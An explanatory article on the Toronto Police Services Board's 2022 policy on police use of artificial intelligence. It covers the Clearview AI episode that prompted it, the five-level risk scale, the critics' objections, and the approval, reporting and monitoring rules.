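# The Toronto Police Services Board's policy on police use of artificial intelligence (2022)

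## Why the Board wrote the policy

"Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology" is a policy of the Toronto Police Services Board (the Board), the civilian body that governs the city's police force. It sets the conditions under which the force may acquire and use AI tools that handle information about members of the public. The Board approved the policy on 28 February 2022 and amended it on 11 January 2024. The policy sorts tools into five levels of risk, forbids those in the highest, and requires the police to get the Board's approval before using any in the next two. The Board began work on the policy after more than a hundred Toronto officers tried the facial recognition service Clearview AI in late 2019 and early 2020 without their chief's knowledge.

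### The Board and the Chief

Ontario law divides control of a city's police between a board and a chief. The Toronto Police Services Board (the Board) consists of elected and appointed civilians who set high-level policy, and the Chief of Police carries it out and reports back, as John Lorinc explains in *Trying to police the way cops use AI-based investigation tools*. The Board's policy, *Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2022), cites the section of the provincial Police Services Act that requires the Chief to run the Toronto Police Service (the Service) in accordance with the Board's objectives, priorities and policies.

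A Board policy binds the Chief, who turns it into instructions for police staff. It is not a law. It creates no offence, it does not apply to other police forces or the companies that sell to them, and the Board can change it by a vote. The Board said it acted because no statute fully governed AI in Ontario or in Canada, and the province had not yet written comprehensive guidelines for its use in policing.

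### Clearview AI in Toronto

Clearview AI is an American company with a search engine for faces. Four Canadian privacy regulators described how it works in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of Clearview AI, Inc* (2021). An automated crawler collects pictures of faces from public web pages, including social media, along with each page's title and link. A neural network (a program that learns patterns from examples) then converts each face into a "vector" of 512 numbers that represents its features. When a police officer uploads a photograph, the software converts that face in the same way and compares the result with every vector in the database. The officer gets back a list of matching pictures, each with a link to its source page. The link makes a match useful because a profile page may well show the person's name, which Clearview says it does not store.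 By the time of the investigation, the database held more than three billion images, including some of children, and the vast majority of the people in it had no connection to any crime.

Most of what the public knows about Toronto's use of the tool comes from *Clearview AI* (2020), an internal review that the Toronto Police Service's Detective Operations finished on 27 March 2020 and marked confidential. ID Tech Wire reported that CBC News later obtained the review through an access to information request.

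According to the review, a detective constable from the Child Exploitation Section attended a victim-identification meeting in the Netherlands in October 2019, where the FBI and the US Department of Homeland Security demonstrated Clearview. The detective tried it there on real Toronto cases. Soon after the detective returned, the company gave the section a free trial, and by the end of the month officers in the Service's cyber centre were also using it. The Service never bought a licence or signed an agreement with the company, so the tool never had to pass the checks that come with a purchase.

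On 11 December the detective showed Clearview to about 100 people at an internal case conference for investigators from Sex Crimes, Homicide and Financial Crimes, and the number of accounts then rose sharply. In January 2020, as the press began to ask whether the software was legal, Global News asked 11 large Canadian law enforcement agencies whether they used it. Toronto's police said they did not. That answer may have been honest, because according to the review's timeline, senior command officers did not hear about Clearview until 4 February. Chief Mark Saunders heard on 5 February and ordered every user to stop that day. The Service then admitted that members had been "informally testing" the software since October, as Jordan Timm reported in *Toronto police admit to using Clearview AI's facial recognition tool*.

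The stop order did not reach everyone. Nine officers opened or used Clearview after 5 February. The review found no wilful disobedience, and officers said they had not known of the order. On 6 March the Chief's office issued a wider order that prohibited any use of AI except in processes the Board and the Service had already approved, and told the professional standards unit to investigate breaches immediately. Every new tool now needed prior approval, but the Service had no good way of giving it. "We didn't have a proper assessment process," Colin Stairs, the Service's chief information officer, later told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics (*Evidence*, 2022).

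### What the internal review counted

Clearview gave the reviewers a list of every account that a Toronto officer had opened, and the reviewers then emailed the account holders several rounds of questions in February and March. The list showed 145 accounts. One officer had opened two, and 29 officers had never used theirs. That left 115 officers, who had run 2,827 searches in total. About four in five of these officers belonged to Detective Operations, and Sex Crimes (35 officers) and Homicide (26) had the most users.

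Of those 115 officers, 51 said they had used the tool for investigations, and the other 64 said they had uploaded pictures only for testing or training. The 51 had used it in 84 criminal investigations, and the review counted 25 of these, or 30 percent, as advanced by Clearview. Officers identified ten victims of child sexual abuse, among others. Two cases had gone to court at least partly on evidence from the tool, although the company had stated in a disclaimer that it did not intend search results as evidence, and its staff would not testify about how the system worked.

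The number of accounts is fairly reliable because it comes from the company's records. The information on purposes and results depends on what officers remembered and chose to tell their own employer, after the Chief had ordered them to stop using Clearview and while an internal investigation was under way. Officers on the advanced cases had made notes about Clearview, and supervisors or members of the review's working group looked at those notes, which provided a useful check. On 30 January, the Child Exploitation Section had asked Clearview to delete Toronto's uploaded pictures and results within 24 hours of each query. Screen captures survived from only two investigations, so nobody could go back through the 2,827 searches to see how often the software had matched a picture to the wrong person.

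The figure of 25 also has no baseline for comparison. Some of those cases might have moved forward by ordinary means, perhaps more slowly, and a survey of users cannot show which. The review is therefore decent evidence that Clearview helped in some serious cases, but it provides no evidence about the tool's error rate. Its finding that the episode carried a low level of risk referred to the Service's criminal investigations, not to the people whose faces officers had searched.

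The review also found that only about 54 percent of all searches had an investigative purpose. Officers ran the remaining 1,300 or so for other reasons, presumably mostly as tests. The problem was worse at the RCMP, the national police. A member of the parliamentary committee cited the federal privacy commissioner's finding that the RCMP could not account for about 85 percent of its Clearview searches, and the RCMP's witness replied that its members had been testing the program on themselves and on celebrities.

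### The regulators' response

The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario (the privacy commissioner) oversees the province's access and privacy laws. Brian Beamish, who held the post in 2020, said that his office did not know Toronto police had used Clearview until the Service contacted it on 5 February. He was relieved that the police had stopped, and questioned whether using the tool would be acceptable in any circumstances. The office had previously made clear that police should consult it about this kind of technology, but Beamish had told Global News a few weeks earlier that Ontario's privacy laws did not require an organisation to contact the commissioner before starting a new program.

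On 2 February 2021, the federal privacy commissioner and the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta published their joint findings on Clearview. The company had argued that it did not need consent because the pictures were already public. The regulators rejected this argument because the legal exception for "publicly available" information does not cover pictures that people post for one purpose and a company then uses for an unrelated one. They also held that even consent would not have made the collection lawful, because collecting billions of faces to sell identification to the police was, in their view, mass surveillance by a private business and not an appropriate purpose. Clearview disagreed with the findings, called the alleged harms hypothetical, and denied that Canadian regulators had jurisdiction over it. It had already left the Canadian market in July 2020.

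These findings concern the company's conduct, not whether Toronto's officers broke any law. But according to four regulators, the collection the officers had been searching should never have existed. Dozens of Canadian police forces had used the software, and nine of them had at first denied it, according to The Logic's *Dozens of Canadian police forces have used Clearview AI facial recognition*.

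### The system the Service had already bought

The Service already had a facial recognition system before it used Clearview. It bought the system from NEC Corporation of America in March 2018 for $451,718 plus annual fees, with money from a provincial grant. The NEC system searches only the Service's own arrest photographs, which numbered about 1.5 million in 2019. The purchase followed a request for proposals and a privacy impact assessment (an advance study of how a system will collect, use and protect personal information), both in 2017. Only six officers with FBI training had access.

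Stairs described the procedure to the parliamentary committee. An investigator with an image, such as a still from a security camera near a homicide, sends it to the forensic identification unit. If the crime is serious enough, a technician runs it through facial recognition and gets a ranked list of possible matches. The technician decides whether any are worth passing on, and the investigator must then confirm the person's identity by other means. At an earlier hearing, on 28 April, Stairs said that the force used no publicly sourced images for facial recognition and called Clearview "a blip" (House of Commons committee, *Evidence*, 2022).

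The Service's early results with facial recognition look strong, though the figures are its own. It ran 1,516 searches between March and December 2018. About 60 percent produced possible matches, and about 80 percent of those led police to identify an offender, according to Biometric Update's *Toronto police using facial recognition as Canadian government ponders rules*. A little under half of all searches therefore led to an identification. When the *Toronto Star* asked about false positives, overall and by ethnic group, the Service answered only that it did not use the technology to make a positive identification.

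The two tools differ most in how the Service came to use them. One went through a tender, a privacy study and a report to the Board, and Beamish's office, on the information it had, found no compliance problem with it. The other spread from colleague to colleague on free accounts. The Service began a facial recognition pilot in 2014, but the system it bought came to public attention only through the Chief's report to the Board in May 2019, more than a year after the purchase. Brenda McPhail of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association complained at the time that there had been "virtually no" public conversation about it. No rule had required the Service to tell the public before buying the system.

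### From draft to vote

Stairs told the committee that the Board had started work on the policy "in response to Clearview", and had made it cover all AI because other tools raise similar problems. Lorinc calls the policy the direct result of public outrage. On its consultation page, *Use of New Artificial Intelligence Technology Policy*, the Board gives more general reasons. It wanted transparency about what the police use, fair treatment, and protection for privacy and other rights, in a field with no established guidelines. But the page's example of a tool that the police could never use, facial recognition software with illegally sourced data that could result in mass surveillance, closely matches the regulators' description of Clearview.

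The Board's staff worked out the risk-based approach with Stairs's office. Before seeking public comment, they consulted the privacy commissioner, the Ontario Human Rights Commission, the Law Commission of Ontario, the Canadian Civil Liberties Association and several academics. They then released a draft for comment, the Toronto Police Services Board's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2021), dated 8 November 2021.

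The Board received more than 40 submissions on the draft policy. Many were from private citizens. Others came from the telecommunications company TELUS, the Law Union of Ontario, a neighbourhood association, the Toronto Police Accountability Coalition and Clearview AI. The Service's own Equity, Inclusion & Human Rights Unit called the draft "a crucial first step" (Toronto Police Service, 2021). Outside groups were more critical. A submission from legal researchers, published by the women's legal advocacy organisation LEAF (2021), urged the Board to put precaution, equality and human rights at the centre of the policy. The Public Interest Advocacy Centre (PIAC) concluded that the draft would not achieve its aim of keeping new technology from introducing or perpetuating bias in police decisions.

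Dubi Kanengisser, the Board adviser people addressed their comments to, told the parliamentary committee that two fears had stood out. People worried that the technology would identify the wrong person, and that if it did work, the police could follow them around the city as they went about their business. Asked whether participants had trusted the process, Kanengisser said that some had and some had not.

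The privacy commissioner's office had commented before the public phase and wrote again on 20 December. According to Lorinc, it asked for a secure and anonymous way for police staff to report colleagues who broke the rules, for instance by sharing an app that nobody had assessed. Clearview had spread in much the same way. The final policy does not mention such a reporting channel.

The Board approved the policy at its public meeting on 28 February 2022, after a presentation by Kanengisser and its executive director, Ryan Teschner. By then, staff had expanded the guiding principles, tightened the definitions, revised the risk levels and strengthened the rules on consultation and monitoring.

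The Board also said that, to its knowledge, the policy would be the first of its kind among Canadian police boards and commissions. UBC News' *All-knowing robots are not inevitable, and other lessons on AI use* (2022) reported that researchers believed it to be the first in Canada, while a city budget document listing the Board's achievements for 2022 calls it the first without qualification. The Board cited no survey of other boards, so the claim rests on what its staff knew and on outside experts not contradicting it. The claim is probably right, but it covers only civilian boards. The RCMP was building its own program to assess new technology at the same time, and planned to have it in place by June 2022.

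## How the policy sorts AI tools by risk

The policy applies only to "AI technology", which it defines more by what a product does with information about people than by how its software works. Under the current text, as amended in January 2024, a product must meet two conditions. It must collect or use information about members of the public or their actions. It must also use "automated analytical problem-solving models" to help or replace police staff when they identify, categorise, prioritise or make other decisions about that information or those people. Examples include machine learning, computer vision (software that interprets images) and predictive tools, but the list is open-ended.

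The November 2021 draft went further and counted any product that needed a privacy impact assessment. Patricia Kosseim, who had succeeded Beamish as privacy commissioner, objected in *The Toronto Police Services Board's Public Consultation* (2021) that this could bring in many products with no AI in them, and the Board dropped the clause. She also asked whether "members of the public" included victims, suspects, job applicants, or police staff. The final text does not define the phrase, so it is unclear whether the policy covers software that screens recruits. The text also does not address data without names or other identifiers. Kosseim had pointed out that a gunshot detector or anonymous crime statistics can lead to more police in a neighbourhood without identifying anyone there. The words "information about members of the public or their actions" are probably broad enough to cover both.

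### When an old tool counts as new

The approval rules apply to "new" AI technology, which includes any AI tool the Service has never used. An ordinary product counts as new if it gains AI features, for example when the supplier of a records system adds automated analysis in an update. An AI tool already in use counts as new if the Service uses it for a new purpose or in new circumstances and the change may substantially alter the data involved. It also counts as new if the Service feeds it data of a substantially different type, level of detail or origin, or links existing sources into a new dataset for it.

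These provisions address "scope creep", in which approval for one use becomes an excuse for others. Thomasen, Dunn and Robertson (2021) had warned the Board about it in *Submission to the Toronto Police Services Board's Use of New Artificial Intelligence*, which was published by LEAF and supported by the Citizen Lab, a technology and human rights research group at the University of Toronto. If the Service wanted to run its face-matching system against driver's licence photographs instead of arrest photographs, the tool would count as new and need a fresh assessment, even though the software would be the same. The word "substantially" weakens the provisions because the police make the first judgment about whether a change is big enough.

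### The five levels

The policy requires the Chief to set up five risk categories that include at least the grounds listed below. It does not rate products by name, so the Service then assesses each tool against these categories.

| Level | Ground | What the ground concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme | No qualified human evaluates the tool's recommendation before consequential action and answers for the decision | Oversight |
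| Extreme | The use results in mass surveillance: monitoring a population or a significant part of it, or analysing indiscriminately collected data about it | Use |
| Extreme | The tool could slow an operator's reaction where lives are at risk | Use |
| Extreme | Bias or other flaws make the tool likely to cause harm or affect a person's rights, even after mitigation | Effects |
| Extreme | The tool predicts how likely a person or group is to offend or reoffend | Use |
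| Extreme | The tool uses data from recorded street stops, including the Service's historical records of them | Data |
| Extreme | The police know or think that the training or transactional data came from an illegal source, or do not know its source | Data |
| High | The police know or think that the data is poor or biased, or do not know its quality | Data |
| High | Malicious actors could influence or bias the training data | Data |
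| High | The tool links biometrics to personal information, as facial recognition does | Use |
| High | The tool could help identify people for arrest, detention or questioning | Use |
| High | The process suggests how to allocate policing resources | Use |
| High | The tool would otherwise be Moderate but lacks independent validation | Software |
| High | Users cannot fully explain the tool's behaviour | Software |
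| Moderate | The human in the loop may have difficulty spotting bias or other failures | Oversight |
| Moderate | The training data is based on the Service's existing data | Data |
| Low | No higher ground applies, and the tool helps police make administrative decisions about members of the public | Use |
| Minimal | Any other AI technology | None |

Training data is the data a tool learns patterns from, and transactional data is what users put into it to get a result. A tool is explainable if its users can understand its results, the reasons for them, and how a different input would have changed them.

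The most serious ground that applies to a tool decides its risk level, even if it is the only one. The policy has no points system, so a tool's other merits cannot offset a forbidden use or illegally sourced data. A tool is Extreme risk if the police cannot find out where its data came from, and High risk if they know the source but not the quality. A supplier that keeps its training data secret therefore risks making its product unusable in Toronto, at least under the policy as written.

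Read literally, the explainability criterion would make almost every modern neural network High risk, whatever its use. Kosseim noted that even the developers of AI models often have difficulty describing how a system reached a particular decision. The Board is very unlikely to have intended this result, because its consultation page gives speech-to-text software as an example of a Low-risk tool.

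The bottom of the scale is also unclear. A product counts as AI technology only if it helps with decisions about people or their information, so few products would fall into the Minimal level. The consultation page's example of a Minimal tool, a translation engine for the Service's website, barely meets that definition. The Public Interest Advocacy Centre (2021) found the distinction between Low and Minimal unclear and suggested merging the two levels.

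### Three tools tested against the criteria

Clearview AI meets at least two of the policy's grounds for an Extreme risk rating. One ground covers data "thought to be illegally sourced", so the police would not need to wait for a court ruling to apply it, even though the company disputes the regulators' finding that it collected its pictures unlawfully. The mass surveillance ground also applies, because every search analyses billions of pictures that the company collected indiscriminately from the web. One could also argue that no qualified human checked the results, since the Service let only a few specially trained officers use its own face-matching system.

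The Service's Equity, Inclusion & Human Rights Unit had asked the Board to define "illegally sourced" (Toronto Police Service (2021)), but the Board did not. The lack of a definition hardly matters for Clearview, but it would matter for a foreign product whose makers gathered their data in a way that is legal in their own country and illegal in Canada.

Face matching against lawfully held photographs is rated High risk. The Toronto Police Service's public list of AI tools gives this rating to NeoFace Reveal, its NEC face-matching system. The tool links biometrics to personal information and helps identify people whom police may question or arrest. The policy's ground concerning biased data probably applies too, because Stairs told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics in April 2022 that photographic systems capture more detail in lighter faces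 than in darker ones. The Service tries to offset this by not treating results below a minimum score as matches. This removes weak matches, but it evens out errors between groups only if a given score means the same thing for each group, and Stairs gave no figures on that.

The lawful source of the photographs and the human checks on every match keep this tool out of the Extreme level. But the ban on data from unknown sources also covers training data, and the public list describes the arrest photographs but not the images used to train NEC's algorithm. If the Service does not know where those images came from, a strict reading of the policy would make the tool Extreme.

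The third example, transcription of body-camera audio, does not fit the Low level as well as the Board's consultation page suggests. Thomasen and colleagues objected that such software can misquote speakers of vernacular English, particularly those from racially marginalised communities, and cited research by Allison Koenecke and colleagues on racial disparities in speech recognition. The tool is High if biased training data causes those errors, or if nobody can fully explain how it turns sounds into words. If the supplier trained it on the Service's own recordings, it is at least Moderate, and would be High if it had not been independently tested. The current definition of Low refers to "administrative decisions", whereas a transcript of a police encounter may become evidence in court.

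High is the more natural reading of the policy as written, though there is a reasonable case for the Board's example. Anyone who doubts a transcript can play the recording, which makes mistakes easier to catch than in most AI tools, and a misheard word usually does less damage than a mistaken face match. But the criteria for High don't include how severe or how likely the harm is.

### From the draft to the final criteria

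The Toronto Police Services Board's November 2021 draft listed five grounds for rating an AI tool Extreme risk and four for rating it High risk. The final policy lists seven of each, and several of the changes match what people asked for in the consultation.

The draft defined mass surveillance as "indiscriminate covert monitoring" of a population. Kosseim pointed out that the draft did not say whether police could conduct mass surveillance openly. Thomasen and colleagues added that a secret program aimed at one community would also fall outside the definition, because it would not be indiscriminate. They also noted that police can conduct mass surveillance by analysing data someone else has already collected. The final definition drops "indiscriminate" and "covert" and adds the analysis of indiscriminately collected data. A network of cameras that scanned every passing face to find one suspect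 would now be rated Extreme, even if police disclosed the cameras to the public. The Board did not adopt a further suggestion to make mass data collection a separate ground for an Extreme rating.

The Board banned tools that predict who will offend, although the Public Interest Advocacy Centre, one of its critics, had asked only that they be placed in the High category, in line with the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI law. The Board also banned tools that use data from recorded street stops, including records from "carding", in which officers stopped people they did not suspect of any particular crime and wrote down their details. Lorinc's March 2022 article already describes the ban on predicting offending. It does not mention the ban on street-stop data, and gives carding as an example of data on which the Service could apparently still train software. Either the Board added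 that ban later or Lorinc missed it.

The Board moved tools that suggest how to allocate resources from Moderate to High risk, as the Public Interest Advocacy Centre had urged. The consultation page had listed software that sends units where they can best suppress crime as High, and software that sends officers to traffic problems as Medium, which the draft also called Moderate. Both are High under the final criteria.

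Kate Robertson, one of Thomasen's co-authors, told Lorinc that the policy seemed to ban the kind of commercial predictive policing software that was popular in cities like Los Angeles in the late 2010s. The policy does ban software that scores people. But software that forecasts where crime will happen, without predicting that any person or group will commit it, fits better under the High-risk category's ground on resources, and the Board could approve it.

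Two other grounds for rating a tool High are new. One covers tools that could help identify people for arrest, detention or questioning. The other, a partial concession to the Board's critics, covers tools that have not been independently validated. Thomasen and colleagues wanted validation to be a condition of buying any tool, and unvalidated tools to be rated High or Extreme wherever human rights were at stake. The final policy raises an unvalidated tool to High only if it would otherwise be Moderate.

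### Objections to the criteria

The Public Interest Advocacy Centre complained mainly that the criteria were imprecise and left the police too much discretion. It cited the *Bridges* case in Britain, in which judges found that the rules on live facial recognition in South Wales did not sufficiently limit where police could use it and on whom. The Service's equity unit also questioned the draft's wording, asking what "quality" of data meant and why the draft mentioned only "malicious actors" when well-meaning people can do harm too. The Board added a definition of explainability and broadened the one for bias, but it left "quality" and "malicious actors" undefined.

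The Public Interest Advocacy Centre also thought the policy put some grounds in too low a risk category. It wanted to ban tools that use biased data and tools that nobody can fully explain, and asked how the Board could approve a tool if the Chief could not say how it worked. The question about explainability has some merit, but banning every tool that cannot be fully explained would rule out most current AI, including tools whose output a person can easily check. The Board kept both grounds in the High risk category.

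Kosseim criticized the design of the scale. The levels have examples but no definitions, and the examples mix harms, flaws in data, limits on oversight and particular uses. This makes it hard to compare two products that do the same job, or to tell whether a safeguard has reduced the risk. Two face-matching systems, one with few errors and one with many, could both be rated High for the same reason. Kosseim proposed that the Service start from specific harms, such as discrimination, loss of autonomy or loss of trust in the police, and rate each by its severity and likelihood. Kosseim also proposed that the Service consider the combined effect of tools that police use together.

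The Board adopted part of this. The final text requires the categories to reflect a tool's "potential to cause harm" and the Chief to consult affected communities when developing them, but it keeps the list of grounds. Kosseim told members of Parliament in 2022 that the Board had not adopted all of the office's recommendations (openparliament.ca). The Board's approach has some merit, because estimates of severity and likelihood would come mostly from the police, who want the tool, and an optimistic estimate is harder to challenge than a plain fact such as whether a system uses biometrics. However, the levels are a crude measure of actual danger, as the transcription example suggests.

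Thomasen and colleagues argued instead that better accuracy would not remove the inequality. Police records show where officers have looked for crime as well as where crime has happened. If software learns from those records, it will send more officers to neighbourhoods that police already watch closely, the officers will record more offences there, and the new records will appear to confirm the software's forecast. This can happen even if every record is accurate and the software performs well when tested against later records. Thomasen and colleagues therefore wanted to ban tools that use historical police data to direct more police to an area.

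The ban on street-stop data removes one of the most disputed sources, and one of the policy's guiding principles is that AI must not increase or perpetuate bias in policing. Otherwise, training a tool on the Service's own data places it only in the Moderate risk category. Robertson told Lorinc that reusing police data in this way was "very high-risk". The Board had a practical reason not to ban the practice outright, since many useful police tools depend on police records. But the proposed ban was narrower, and the Board could have adopted it without affecting searches of arrest photographs or fingerprints.

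Much of the scheme also relies on the human in the loop. The final text requires this person to be "qualified", a word missing from the draft, but does not specify the qualifications. Kosseim warned of "automation bias", the tendency to defer to a machine because it seems more objective than one's own judgment. Checking a forecast of next week's burglaries against the thousands of records behind it is much harder than comparing two photographs of faces, yet this kind of difficulty places a tool only in the Moderate category. Kristen Thomasen told UBC News after the vote that the policy also holds officers individually accountable for decisions they make with AI, when the fault may lie in the force's reliance on the system.

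At the April 2022 hearing, the Conservative MP Ryan Williams said that almost every witness before the committee had called for a moratorium on police use of facial recognition. Thomasen and colleagues had objected that the High rating let police keep using the technology under oversight, although researchers had already shown that many such systems reproduce inequality. Stairs did not think the Service needed a moratorium and compared its searches of arrest photographs after a serious crime to witness testimony.

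Dubi Kanengisser, who led the drafting of the policy, said on the Board's behalf that all biometric tools were High risk and that nobody could weigh facial recognition without knowing the particular use (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #17 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*). Facial recognition can help police solve cases and rescue victims of abuse, and the policy makes the Service justify each use. Kanengisser said unacceptable uses would include tracking people en masse, relying on technology that misidentifies many people, and arresting someone on a match that no human had confirmed.

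The reply is a fair argument against a ban on all biometrics, which would also have covered the automated fingerprint matching that the Service uses. It is less convincing against a temporary halt to facial recognition, because it assumes the Service can measure a system's errors and the Board will refuse a system that makes too many. The policy sets no maximum error rate. It also does not specify the crimes for which police may use facial recognition, although the Service's own equity unit had asked the Board to specify them.

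## How a tool is approved, monitored and reported

The Toronto Police Services Board's policy sets no limit on errors, so much depends on what the Board learns about a tool and when. The policy requires the Service to assess a new AI tool's risk before seeking money for the tool, acquiring it, putting a tool it already has to a new use, or signing an agreement to acquire, share or use a tool. Seeking money includes applying for grants and accepting donations. Acquiring a tool includes getting it for free, so a free trial like the one that brought Clearview AI into the Service would now need a risk assessment first. Police staff may not use a new AI tool until the Service has approved it and trained them, and the Chief must train all staff to recognise new AI tools.

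The approval a tool needs then depends on its risk level. The Service must drop a tool rated Extreme. For a High or Moderate tool, the Chief must report to the Board and get its approval before the Service buys, uses or deploys it. The Chief can adopt a Low tool without the Board's approval, but must tell the Board "at the earliest possible opportunity" and explain the rating. Minimal tools need no report, according to the Toronto Police Services Board's consultation page.

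The Toronto Police Services Board's 2021 draft required the Chief to report to the Board on a High- or Moderate-risk tool before the Service sought funding for it. The final policy is looser on this point and requires only the Service's own risk assessment before then. The Service could therefore apply for a grant, as it did for its NEC face-matching system, and be promised the money before the Chief reports to the Board. The Board could still refuse the project, but that is harder once someone else has agreed to pay for it.

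### The Chief's report and the Board's options

The Chief's report on a High or Moderate tool must cover at least sixteen items, which fall into ten groups.

| Subject | What the Chief must provide |
|---|---|
| Need | The operational need, how the tool improves on current practice, and how the Service intends to use it |
| Risk | The risk level, the reasons for it, and why the Service wants to go ahead anyway |
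| Law | The legal authority to collect the information, the steps to keep use lawful, and any likely challenge to the tool's output as evidence in court |
| Data | How the tool works, where its training data came from, what it collects, how long the Service keeps the information, and evidence that the tool is valid, accurate and secure |
| Vendor | The supplier's record on data security and ethics |
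| Assessments | The privacy impact assessment, other risk analyses, possible unintended effects on protected groups, and the supporting documents |
| Consultation | Feedback from the privacy commissioner, the Ministry of the Attorney General, independent experts, affected communities and the general public |
| Mitigation | Plans to reduce the risks, audit the tool's use, and notify the privacy commissioner or another authority of serious breaches or malfunctions |
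| Cost | The price of the tool and of training, and any savings |
| Indicators | Measures that will show whether the tool works and whether it does unexpected harm |

The draft had fourteen items. The Board added the evaluation of the vendor and made consultation a separate item. It also removed a phrase that let the Service consult outsiders "as appropriate". In *IPC Comments on Toronto Police Services Board's Use of New Artificial Intelligence*, the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario had asked for criteria for when the Service must consult the public before deploying a tool. The final policy contains no such criteria. It requires the Chief to report feedback from the public on every High or Moderate tool, but either a month-long web form or a series of public meetings would seem to satisfy this requirement.

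A report of this kind depends on the checks behind it, and Toronto's Auditor General recently found gaps in two of them. Anderson (2026), in *Audit of the Toronto Police Service's Information Technology Governance*, found five systems holding personal data for which the Service had no documents showing that it had dealt with every finding of the privacy impact assessment before the system went live. The auditors also reviewed security reports from three vendors and found that the Service did not know about risks identified in two of them. These findings concern police technology in general, and the five systems may not include any AI, but the policy relies on the same kinds of checks.

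After reading the Chief's report, the Board has four options. It can seek an independent review of the Chief's recommendations, ask for more analysis, allow a pilot on terms that reduce the risk of biased decisions, or approve the tool and add conditions. The draft policy mentioned neither pilots nor independent reviews. The policy does not list refusal as an option, but the Board can stop a tool by withholding approval, because the Service cannot go ahead without it.

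The policy does not require the Service to get independent verification that a tool is reliable, necessary and proportionate, as Kate Robertson told Lorinc. The evidence of accuracy must meet "industry standards", but it can come from the company selling the product. An outside review happens only if the Board asks for one, and the Board would have to know enough about the technology to see that a review was needed.

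### What the public and prosecutors are told

Before the Service deploys a new AI tool that collects data about the public or helps police make decisions about them, the Chief must carry out a public engagement strategy in proportion to the risk. The strategy's stated aim is to "transparently inform the public", which is a weaker duty than asking for their views. For high-risk tools, the Chief must also consult the public after deployment and report the results.

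The policy contains two requirements, neither of them in the draft, to inform prosecutors, known in Canada as the Crown, about AI. Prosecutors have to disclose evidence to the defence, and an accused person can hardly challenge a face match without knowing about it. If a decision made with the help of AI may lead to charges, the police must include the tool's possible influence in what they disclose to the Crown. The Chief must also have a strategy for telling the Crown about the risks of any tool that needs a judge's authorisation or may affect a criminal case.

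The Service must keep an up-to-date public list of its High, Moderate and Low tools. Anyone with a concern about a particular tool can submit it through a page on the Board's website, the Toronto Police Services Board's *Concerns pertaining to Artificial Intelligence technologies used by the Service*. The Board's executive director then decides what to do with it:

- If the tool is High or Moderate and the Chief still owes the Board a report on how it has performed, the director attaches a summary of the concerns to that report.
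- If the concern suggests that the Service rated the tool too low, the director tells the Board at the earliest opportunity.
- Other concerns go into an annual summary.
- If the message amounts to a formal complaint about the police, the director tells the sender how to file one or passes it to the Chief.

The form is valuable because few other parts of the policy give outsiders a way to challenge a tool's rating. But people can only object to tools they have heard of, and the list does not have to include Minimal tools. For a Low tool, it needs only the name, the maker and a short description of the type of technology, which gives people little information to show that the tool belongs in a higher level.

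The Board considers all the required reports at its regular public meetings. The Chief can put information that the law allows to be kept secret in a confidential attachment, but must leave the rest of the report public. If full openness could undermine an investigative method, the Service is still supposed to publish as much as it can, enough to assure the public that the tool is reliable and its use justified.

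### The schedule after deployment

Most of the later deadlines are counted from full deployment. The table shows these deadlines for tools fully deployed on 1 January 2027.

| Requirement | High | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor the approved indicators until | 1 January 2029 | 1 January 2028 | Not required |
| First report to the Board by | 1 April 2028 | 1 April 2028 | Not required |
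| Second report to the Board by | 1 April 2029 | Not required | Not required |
| Review the tool's quality and whether the Service still needs it | At least every two years | At least every five years | Not required |
| Check whether its use or risk level has changed | At least every five years | At least every five years | At least every five years |

Monitoring starts when the Service begins to deploy the tool. In each report, the Chief must describe how the Service has used the tool, whether that use was lawful, how the tool performed on the indicators, what concerns people raised, and whether the Service wants to keep it. The Board then decides whether the Service may continue using the tool, and can order more monitoring.

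The 2021 draft required twelve months of monitoring, one report within fifteen months, and a review every five years for both High and Moderate tools. The final text adds a second year of monitoring and a second report for High tools, and requires a review of them every two years. The second year is useful for a tool like facial recognition because a criminal case may take more than a year to reach trial, and problems with a match may not come out until then.

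The schedule has two gaps. First, the policy does not define full deployment, so a tool that stays in a pilot or a slow rollout might not reach its first reporting deadline for years. The Board can prevent this by setting an end date when it approves a pilot. Second, the Chief carries out the two-year and five-year reviews but does not have to report the results to the Board unless the Service finds that it has put the tool to a substantially new use. In this example, the Board could therefore hear nothing more about the High tool after April 2029 unless it had asked for further reports.

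The Board must also review the policy at least once every three years, and look in particular at any tools whose risk the Service may have rated too low. Anderson recommended a shorter cycle because AI is changing quickly, and wanted the policy to be flexible enough to treat administrative uses differently from policing.

### From policy to police procedure

The Chief instructs police staff through a Service procedure. The Toronto Police Service published a draft AI procedure on 24 November 2022 and took comments until 23 December. It later posted six of the responses, two of which describe the draft in some detail.

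Eight researchers, most at Concordia and McGill universities in Montreal, wrote *Feedback on Artificial Intelligence Procedures* (Brandusescu, Jones, Linder and colleagues, 2022). A criminologist and a doctoral student who study police technology wrote *Toronto Police Service Seeks Input on Artificial Intelligence Procedures* (Saulnier and Konikoff, 2022).

Under the draft, a proposal started as an "Idea" and went through a business review and a first screening for AI. Staff filled in a form called TPS 209 and used a set of risk questions called the Risk Escalator. The papers then went to a new Artificial Intelligence Technology Committee, which decided whether the tool was "sensitive", meaning that it could affect rights or privacy or lead to marginalisation or discrimination. Testing and consultation with stakeholders came next, and the committee then evaluated the tool again. Two managers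 prepared the main studies only after that evaluation. One wrote a privacy impact assessment, and the other wrote an AI assessment covering the tool's function, data, security, known biases and test results. After the committee's final approval, the proposal could go to the Board.

Brandusescu and colleagues thought this order was wrong because the committee could not sensibly decide whether a tool was sensitive without knowing what data it used or how it might be biased, and it would get that information only near the end. They proposed starting both assessments at the first screening and adding to them at each stage. The order is also hard to reconcile with the policy, which forbids the Service to use a High or Moderate tool before the Board approves it and gives the Board the power to authorise pilots. A test with invented data would probably be harmless, but one on real people's photographs,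 before anyone had finished the privacy study, would look much like what officers did with Clearview.

Saulnier and Konikoff were more positive and called the draft clear and workable, but they were surprised to find no legal review among the steps, although the Service's lawyers had a seat on the committee. They also pointed out that an "Idea" often begins with a vendor's pitch or a free trial at a conference, and suggested that the process start from a problem the police need to solve.

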